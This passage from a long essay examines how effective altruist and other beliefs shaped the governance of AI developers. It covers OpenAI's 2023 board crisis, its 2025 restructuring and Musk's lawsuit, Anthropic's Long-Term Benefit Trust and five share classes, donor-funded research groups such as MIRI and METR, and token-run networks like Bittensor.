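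The directors still had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). It also supplied the computing power and had rights to use the technology, so it could credibly offer to rebuild the company within Microsoft. Employees were about to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Many were surely also loyal to Altman and angry at directors who would not explain themselves. The founders had designed the 2019 structure to stop investors from buying control, but it did not prevent an investor from hiring away the staff.

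### Effective altruists against accelerationists?

Some evidence supports the popular account. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had backed OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. A month before the vote, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it. Shear had said before taking the job that AI development should slow down.

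The employees also wrote in their letter that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever attributed a similar remark to Toner. He also testified that, on the Saturday, the board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he had opposed the idea and that Toner had been the most supportive. Few ordinary boards would consider handing a company to its competitor, but the Charter committed OpenAI to helping a careful rival under some conditions, so a director could take the idea seriously without being an effective altruist.

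But Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes and could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. Sutskever did worry a great deal about the dangers of advanced AI, so his case is less clear than that of D'Angelo, who ran a technology company and kept his board seat after Altman returned.

Sutskever also seems to have started the process. Toner testified at the 2026 trial that one starting point was an approach from Sutskever, according to Global News. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

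His concerns were largely about honesty, as were those of Murati, an executive with no vote on the board and no known connection to effective altruism. She testified that she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner told the court that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She had said the same in a 2024 interview, and added that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

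According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree.

Statements from the time also suggest that ideology was not the cause of Altman's removal. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job and that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to investigate, found a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

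Altman was also an odd champion for accelerationists, and their celebration of his return doesn't make him one of them. Six months earlier, he had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, and he had signed a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

None of these witnesses was neutral. The former directors had reason to say they fired Altman over his honesty, since that explanation makes them look less like zealots. WilmerHale worked for the board that had replaced them, and that board had reason to reassure customers about safety. Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that Altman was untrustworthy. Still, people on different sides of the crisis complained that Altman was not candid, including two who had signed the letter to bring him back. The directors had made the same complaint on the day they fired him.

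Candour and safety are also hard to separate on a board like this one. Outside directors who meet a few times a year learn about a company's safety checks mostly from its chief executive. At the trial, Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), an expert on nonprofits who testified for Musk replied that no board could accept this if it was true. The court never ruled on the allegation. But a director who thinks AI could kill people on a large scale will find such a lie much harder to forgive than one who sees the company as a software business.

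The evidence suggests that distrust of Altman caused the dismissal and that ideology affected how far some directors would go. A conventional startup board would probably have called its largest investor before firing a chief executive, especially when employees were about to sell shares. These directors thought their duty was to the mission and acted accordingly. Critics of effective altruism are right that this was unusual, but OpenAI's founders had written that duty into its legal documents, so the directors did not need to get it from the movement.

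### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. On December 27 OpenAI (2024) published a plan to convert. A public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer be in charge, but it would hold shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

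Some of the sharpest criticism came from former employees. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left for Anthropic, complained that charitable programmes of this kind were much less ambitious than making AGI benefit all of humanity. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the company free to become a normal one. Both objections appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to public benefit model draws criticism from former executives*. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. In February, Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman turned him down with a joke, but the offer made it harder to argue for a low price.

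None of these critics could block the plan, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could challenge it in court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

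On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor, the chairman, attributed the decision to advice from civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. OpenAI did not accept that the law required it to abandon the plan. Ten days after the announcement, it was still telling Bonta that many of the legal arguments in a critics' petition would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

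In a letter to staff announcing the change, Altman also explained it in terms of his beliefs about who should have AI. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days had wanted to keep AI with a few trusted people who could "handle it", whereas he favored "democratic AI", meaning powerful tools for everyone. He wrote that reaching everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. He argued that the cap on profits had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

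The argument about the cap makes sense, since the founders had feared a single controller. But Altman gave this reason after the fact, and it suited investors who had already made conversion a condition of their funding. He also cited xAI as another public benefit corporation, a year after xAI had given up that status.

### The settlement of October 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit's stake in the new company would exceed $100 billion. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, still asked both attorneys general to reject the deal. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the enterprise had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023. On this view, the failed dismissal had already shown that the nonprofit was in control only in name.

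Both attorneys general decided not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which will give it more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

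Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compares the old structure with the plan and the outcome. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The company's management | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointments to the company's board, and safety and security decisions |
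| Is AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| What can attorneys general oversee? | The nonprofit's management of the company | Almost nothing in the company | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and 20 agreed conditions |

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and does not depend on its 26% stake. As Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation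 would appoint the replacements. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine in ten of the other shares would have to support it.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director had to stay off it too. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in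 the company's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights.

California had its own interests in the deal. The memorandum's first condition is that the Foundation and the company both keep their headquarters in the state, and Bonta listed this among the concessions he had won in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The Foundation's board is allowed to give up its Class N stock, but it would then lose its guaranteed power to appoint the company's directors and its veto over steps such as selling the company or rewriting its mission.

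Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but a significant downgrade from the 2019 structure. It most regretted that the Foundation had lost the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialise it, but that exclusion is gone. The coalition also worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, because the extra shares it offers depend on rapid growth.

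Others thought the price was too low. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Outsiders can't fully check this because OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant. If AGI proves as valuable as OpenAI's leaders expected in 2019, the nonprofit exchanged the largest part of its claim, the profits above the caps, for a minority of the shares.

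The founders' beliefs contributed to this outcome indirectly. In 2015 they made OpenAI a charity instead of an ordinary company and permanently dedicated its property to charitable purposes. Two state attorneys general had authority over the conversion ten years later only because of that choice. By late 2024 the board was prepared to give up control of the business, and the nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general insisted on it.

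### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that his donation of $38 million to a nonprofit had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft. All three denied wrongdoing. Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the 2025 restructuring undone.

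In his closing argument, reported by Bloomberg, Molo said the Foundation was in charge in name only. He said it mainly made grants and had hired its first employees a month before the trial. He compared OpenAI's defence to that of a robber who takes $1 million and points out that he left $100 million in the bank. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that no document or witness showed that Musk had attached conditions to his gifts or that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. She added that Musk himself had joined the talks about a for-profit company.

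On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had filed his suit too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had made a binding promise or broken one.

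Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he called the ruling "a free license to loot charities" for anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal is publicly known.

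### The board since the restructuring

AP (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Bracy and Aguilar say the OpenAI Foundation would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that wants US securities regulators to make OpenAI explain the risks to investors. One risk is that the company's documents do not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has the final say, so shareholders can't know in advance which products it could stop.

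The Foundation's board has grown to 11 members. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both its board and the company's in July 2026. In September the Foundation appointed to its board Paul Christiano, the researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy at the time of its 2017 grant. He had since led alignment research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit research centre and worked on AI testing for the US government. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee and may attend meetings of the company's board without a vote. His appointment met the requirement that a second director serve only the Foundation, about six weeks before the deadline.

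That leaves nine people who sit on both boards. As Foundation directors, they are supposed to supervise decisions they made as company directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year after the settlement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement, and reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally own shares in Cerebras. The settlement requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on conflicting duties, but it does not stop them from serving on both.

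The Foundation could still replace the company's directors, who could dismiss Altman. He now has a vote on both boards, and D'Angelo is the only other director left from before Altman's dismissal. The employees and investors who forced the earlier board to back down own much of the company. The main new check is the attorneys general's power to go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission or break the agreed conditions. According to Bracy and Aguilar, California's attorney general has confirmed that an investigation of OpenAI is under way.

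## Effective altruism and Anthropic's trust

In January 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who had led safety and policy there, became president. Both had worked under OpenAI's hybrid structure, and they chose a different one for Anthropic, which has no parent charity. It sells shares like any other company, but people with no financial stake in it elect most of its board.

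### Why outsiders might need the last word

The argument for this arrangement is that someone who does not profit from releasing a model should be able to stop the release, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. As an invented example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, at a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Shareholders who thought only about money would favor the release, because their expected loss would be $1 billion, a thousandth of the company's value. The expected death toll would be 8 million. Effective altruists worry about this kind of gamble because they judge a small chance of an enormous harm by multiplying the harm by its probability.

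Anthropic made a similar case in economic terms when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. It wrote about externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. The general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over its terms. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, including "fundamental threats to humanity", and that laws had not yet adapted. The directors of a public benefit corporation may take such harms into account, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to also be accountable to someone other than stockholders.

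Anthropic did not expect many conflicts between safety and profit, because it believed that safety research requires the most advanced models and that commercial success pays for them. The trust would stay out of ordinary business and focus on rare, extreme decisions, such as whether the company's leaders test a future model for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market.

Some people who share the fear of catastrophe reject this reasoning because they think building such models is itself the danger, whoever elects the board. Another objection is that the trust is undemocratic. Trustees without shares have no financial reason to gamble with other people's lives, but they don't represent the public, which has no vote on who they are. The trust fits the preference for expert governance that Oldenburg and Papyshev found among influential thinkers in effective altruism.

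### The founders' ties to the movement

Dario Amodei was one of the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. While he was at OpenAI, he shared a house with Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Much of Anthropic's early money also came from people in or near the movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to research on AI risk, led its $124 million first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The second round, announced in 2022, raised $580 million. About $500 million of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the best-known effective altruists. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.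 Dario Amodei has said he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Another link to the movement was Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

Anthropic's founders do not accept the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and said she thought the term was a bit outdated. By then the FTX scandal and the fight over OpenAI's board had made the label a liability for a company seeking customers and government contracts. Outsiders cannot determine what the founders privately believe, but it is well documented that effective altruists were among their relatives, housemates, advisers and first investors.

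Those investors mattered for the company's governance, because an investor who fears catastrophe may be more willing than an ordinary venture capitalist to give up future control of the board. Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first funding round in 2021. This was two years before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and before Amazon or Google had invested, so the trust can't have been a response to either. It is therefore more likely to have come from belief than most of the structures at OpenAI, which its founders designed after they had run short of money.

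### How the trust works

The committee had not yet elected anyone when Anthropic replaced it with the trust in 2023. The company created a class of stock, Class T, which only the trust may hold and which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number grew with time and with the money Anthropic raised, from one director out of five to two and then three, and the trust was to have a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed the majority because a young company works best with simple governance and because it wanted time to correct an experimental design. At the same time, it gave its newer investors a board seat of their own.

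The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board searched for a year before it chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, the trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors before they appoint anyone. Trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or when the burden of a request would clearly far outweigh its value. OpenAI's former directors complained that Altman told them too little, and a written right to information is better than relying on the chief executive's candour.

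In its stock-market filing, Anthropic denies the trustees authority over strategy or daily business (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that the trust can block important decisions, in an article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). In 2023, Anthropic itself described only a right to advance notice of certain steps. These include handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's study of the company's charter. Trustees who disliked such a plan would have to stop it through the directors they had elected.

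### Could stockholders overrule it?

By 2024 critics close to effective altruism were asking whether the trust had any real power. Anthropic had included what it called a "failsafe", which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages or the trust agreement itself. Morley and colleagues describe two other ways to make amendments, both of which need the trustees' consent. One also needs the stockholders' consent. The other needed the directors' consent instead, and expired once the trust could elect a majority of the board.

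The critics argued that trustees who know that stockholders can abolish their powers may never dare to use them. They also feared that Amazon and Google, which had by then invested billions, could supply the votes. Anthropic's general counsel replied that neither company held voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards the majority. The reply did not address the other stockholders. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's. Fortune described the investors' power to end the trust by a supermajority as a key difference between the two, and called it a "kill switch".

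The trust was also slow to use its power. It was due to elect its first director in 2023 but did not choose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in early 2026, but Anthropic did not announce then that the trust had chosen him. On April 14 the company announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston said the trust had "kinda" come to elect a majority as promised.

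Kreps resigned in May, apparently because of a conflict of interest. The trust had still not filled the seat on October 7, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: the two Amodeis, elected by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors. The trust's directors had therefore lost their majority after only a few weeks, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat, and nothing suggests that anyone stopped them. Leaving it empty suggests that they did not expect a close vote.

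loops also found nothing in the charter that allowed stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic made the agreement public on October 26, when it filed for its stock-market listing. It is one of 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, catalogues. After a close reading of the main filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

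The trust appoints most of the board, and neither Amazon nor the public can take that power away by voting, so "powerless" was too strong a word. But the people best placed to overrule the trust are those it is meant to supervise and their staff.

### From alignment research to central banking

Anthropic's board picked its first five trustees mainly from effective altruism and the study of AI risk:

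- Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems honest and controllable
- Zach Robinson, the interim chief executive of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures US
- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded
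- Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has recommended
- Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, who had worked on catastrophic risks for years

Matheny left within months, and Christiano left in 2024. By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the five still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

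Cuéllar's move shows that trustees who own no stake in Anthropic can still have a financial interest in pleasing its management, because they may hope for a senior job there. There is no evidence that such a hope affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

As of October 2026, none of the four trustees is a specialist in AI safety. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The directors it has elected are not AI safety specialists either, having made their careers in business or government. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's committee on safety and risk.

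Effective altruism may have shaped the trust's design, but it has had less and less to do with who runs it. One argument for this change is that AI now raises questions about weapons, unemployment and financial stability, on which Fontaine and Bernanke know more than an alignment researcher would. Another is that they are better known. OpenAI's investors and staff easily dismissed two little-known directors as ideologues in November 2023, and it would be harder to do that to a former chair of the Federal Reserve. But the original argument for the trust was about extreme events, and trustees have to recognise such an event before they can act on it.

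### Five classes of stock

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling about $81 billion of stock at $83 a share. Anthropic calls its capital structure "novel" in the filing. It divides money and votes among five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
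| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | One share, held by a company that the co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | One share, held by the trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Anthropic's largest suppliers cannot vote in its elections because they hold Class N shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the offering. Neither can vote on general matters. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering. These shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about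 5% of the company into a new Public Benefit Fund, which will make donations and may support people who have lost their jobs to AI.

Seven co-founders share control of Class F: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not one of them, although he has worked at Anthropic since its founding and the company still calls him a co-founder. The seven can name successors in a confidential ranked list. Class F disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, and issuing more stock to the public does not dilute it.

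### A shareholder vote and a board election

If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish its full safety tests before every release, the founders could defeat the proposal even if every public shareholder voted for it. The founders' single share carries 501 of every 1,000 votes, leaving at most 499 for all the Class A stock. The proposal would fail even if the founders did not vote the Class A shares they also own. It would fail by the same margin if the public owned 99% of the company's value.

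At least four of the seven founders have to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, the public decides the outcome, because a mirror-voting rule splits the share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. Class A then supplies about 349 votes for the proposal and the founders' share about 351, so it passes with 700 out of 1,000. A deadlock requires an abstention or an empty place, since seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority.

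A board election works differently because there are two separate votes. The general vote fills three of the seven seats, and the trust fills the other four, where neither the founders nor the public shareholders have a vote. If public shareholders were unhappy with the company's profits and put forward their own candidates, the founders would have enough votes to win all three general seats, leaving the public with none.

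If the trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the founders' three, and the founders' 50.1% can't remove them. In theory they could dismiss Dario Amodei. But they have a majority of only one, so a single defection or vacancy would end it, as Kreps's departure showed. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, which would leave the trustees full control of only three.

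Before the flotation, investors filled one seat themselves. Afterwards, the corresponding seat was filled by the general vote, which the founders win. The trust kept the same number of seats, so the founders gained power that outside investors lost.

### The mission or the founders?

In the filing, Anthropic justifies giving its co-founders extra voting power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted by KSL. The company was about to sell stock to investors who might want faster growth and less caution, so it had a reason to limit their influence. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the plan as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, and reports that Anthropic's leaders had not previously had extra voting power.

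However, the trust already provided much of that insulation. Under Delaware law, shareholders can't merge the company or rewrite its charter unless the board proposes it first, and the trust elects most of the board. Without the founders' share, public shareholders could have chosen three directors, changed some of the company's internal rules and refused to approve a merger, but they could not have taken control. Class F added some protection for the mission, since a hostile minority on the board can cause trouble and one more vacancy could turn it into a majority. Its clearer effect was to give the founders three seats and a veto over any merger or charter change that the trust's directors might want.

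Founders with very different politics have chosen a similar voting arrangement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares Anthropic with Palantir, the data-analysis company that works for armies and intelligence agencies. Peter Thiel, a Palantir co-founder who has called himself a libertarian, controls just under half of its votes with two colleagues through a special class of stock, also called Class F. Effective altruism is therefore not needed to explain Anthropic's version, because founders who are about to sell a large part of their company have an ordinary reason to want it.

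More unusually, each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg estimates that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. At that price, a founder who fulfills the pledge will give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge is a real sacrifice and resembles the 10% pledge that Dario Amodei signed long before Anthropic existed. It is good evidence that the founders are not mainly after personal wealth.

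The seven founders would give up very little power through their donations. Their stake would fall from roughly a tenth of the company to about 2%, but they would still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Management may even keep the votes of some donated shares. Rijo found two agreements among the exhibits that permanently give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that hold Anthropic stock. If the founders believed that nobody should have the last word merely because of a financial stake, they could have given the votes away with the money, for example to the trust. They seem to believe only that investors should not have the last word and that they themselves can be trusted with much of the control.

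How well the mission is protected depends on who threatens it. Both the founders and the trust can refuse if outside shareholders demand a reckless release, but only the trust can stop the founders if they want one. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could then turn to the employees. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Through Class E, Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on some matters, which they lose if they join a competitor. They might use it to defend a cautious trust against the founders, or they might behave as OpenAI's employees did, especially since so many of them own valuable stock.

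Neither special share protects Anthropic from the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic had promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and other suppliers have rights over when money arrives and what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has pressured the company. But Microsoft's computing power helped decide the outcome of OpenAI's 2023 leadership dispute, even though Microsoft had no vote on the board. A trust that wanted to slow Anthropic down for a year would need a way to keep paying these bills.

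Nobody outside the company knows how the trust would act in such a dispute, because there is no public record of its directors overruling management. It may have influenced decisions in private, and directors who have confidence in the chief executive have no reason to overrule him. For now, the trust is a credible barrier against outside investors, but it has not been tested against the founders.

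### Research groups that answer to donors

Effective altruists have also funded nonprofits, which have no shareholders. These include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and measures how long a task they can complete. METR began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. The boards of MIRI and METR don't answer to investors, so neither organization needs anything like Class T stock to help disinterested people resist pressure for profit.

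Nonprofits depend on grants, so although donors can't vote, their opinion of the work can determine how large an organization becomes and which of its projects survive. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but said it had strong reservations about the research. A year later, after an outside expert had praised some of that research, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Thiel had been an important donor in MIRI's early years, so its support came from more than one political camp.

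METR has tried to limit this dependence by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so they can't punish a bad result by withholding a fee. It still needs the companies to give it access to their models, and it relies on philanthropists for its budget. The largest early commitment, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organizer TED brings together.

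Organizations funded by donors can take positions that no company could. MIRI can call for an end to frontier AI development because it has no AI products to sell. But a few rich people decide which warnings get funded, and they may have investments in AI companies. Tallinn, for example, has given money to MIRI and also led the first investment in Anthropic.

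## Libertarians and other decentralists: AI networks run by tokens

OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust both rely on a few people to use their power well. Decentralists would rather nobody had that power. Some have built networks where anyone can earn a share of the ownership and software is meant to do most of what a board would do. The best known is Bittensor, which pays people for AI work in its own token, TAO.

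### The case against having a controller

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, co-founded Bittensor. Schwartz (2024), in *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor*, quotes him dismissing the fear that AIs will take over the world as "what they'd like to sell". Steeves worries instead that AI will concentrate power so much that people are in effect slaves to a few massive companies. He calls this "the Elysium outcome", after a film in which the rich have left a ruined Earth to everyone else.

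In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini gives a free-market version of the argument. Capitalism depends on people being able to trade voluntarily for what they need. If only some people can get the most capable AI, success will depend on favor and influence instead of on serving customers.

Decentralists think concentrated power is dangerous no matter who holds it, because any board, trust or government agency can be captured, pressured or bought. They can cite the defeat of OpenAI's board in 2023. They think it would be safer if nobody held that kind of power. That requires ownership open to anyone who contributes, so that no investor starts out in charge, and rules written in code that runs on many independent computers, so that nobody can change them alone.

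This idea comes from the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers, many of them libertarians, who argued in the early 1990s that people should protect their freedom with encryption and not wait for legislators. "Cypherpunks write code," one of them, Eric Hughes, wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). Bitcoin applied the idea to money. Its creator, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote in 2008 that it was "very attractive to the libertarian viewpoint". No company issues bitcoins. Computers called miners compete to earn new coins by adding transactions to a shared ledger, and the software limits the supply to 21 million. Bitcoin kept running after Nakamoto stopped taking part around 2011.

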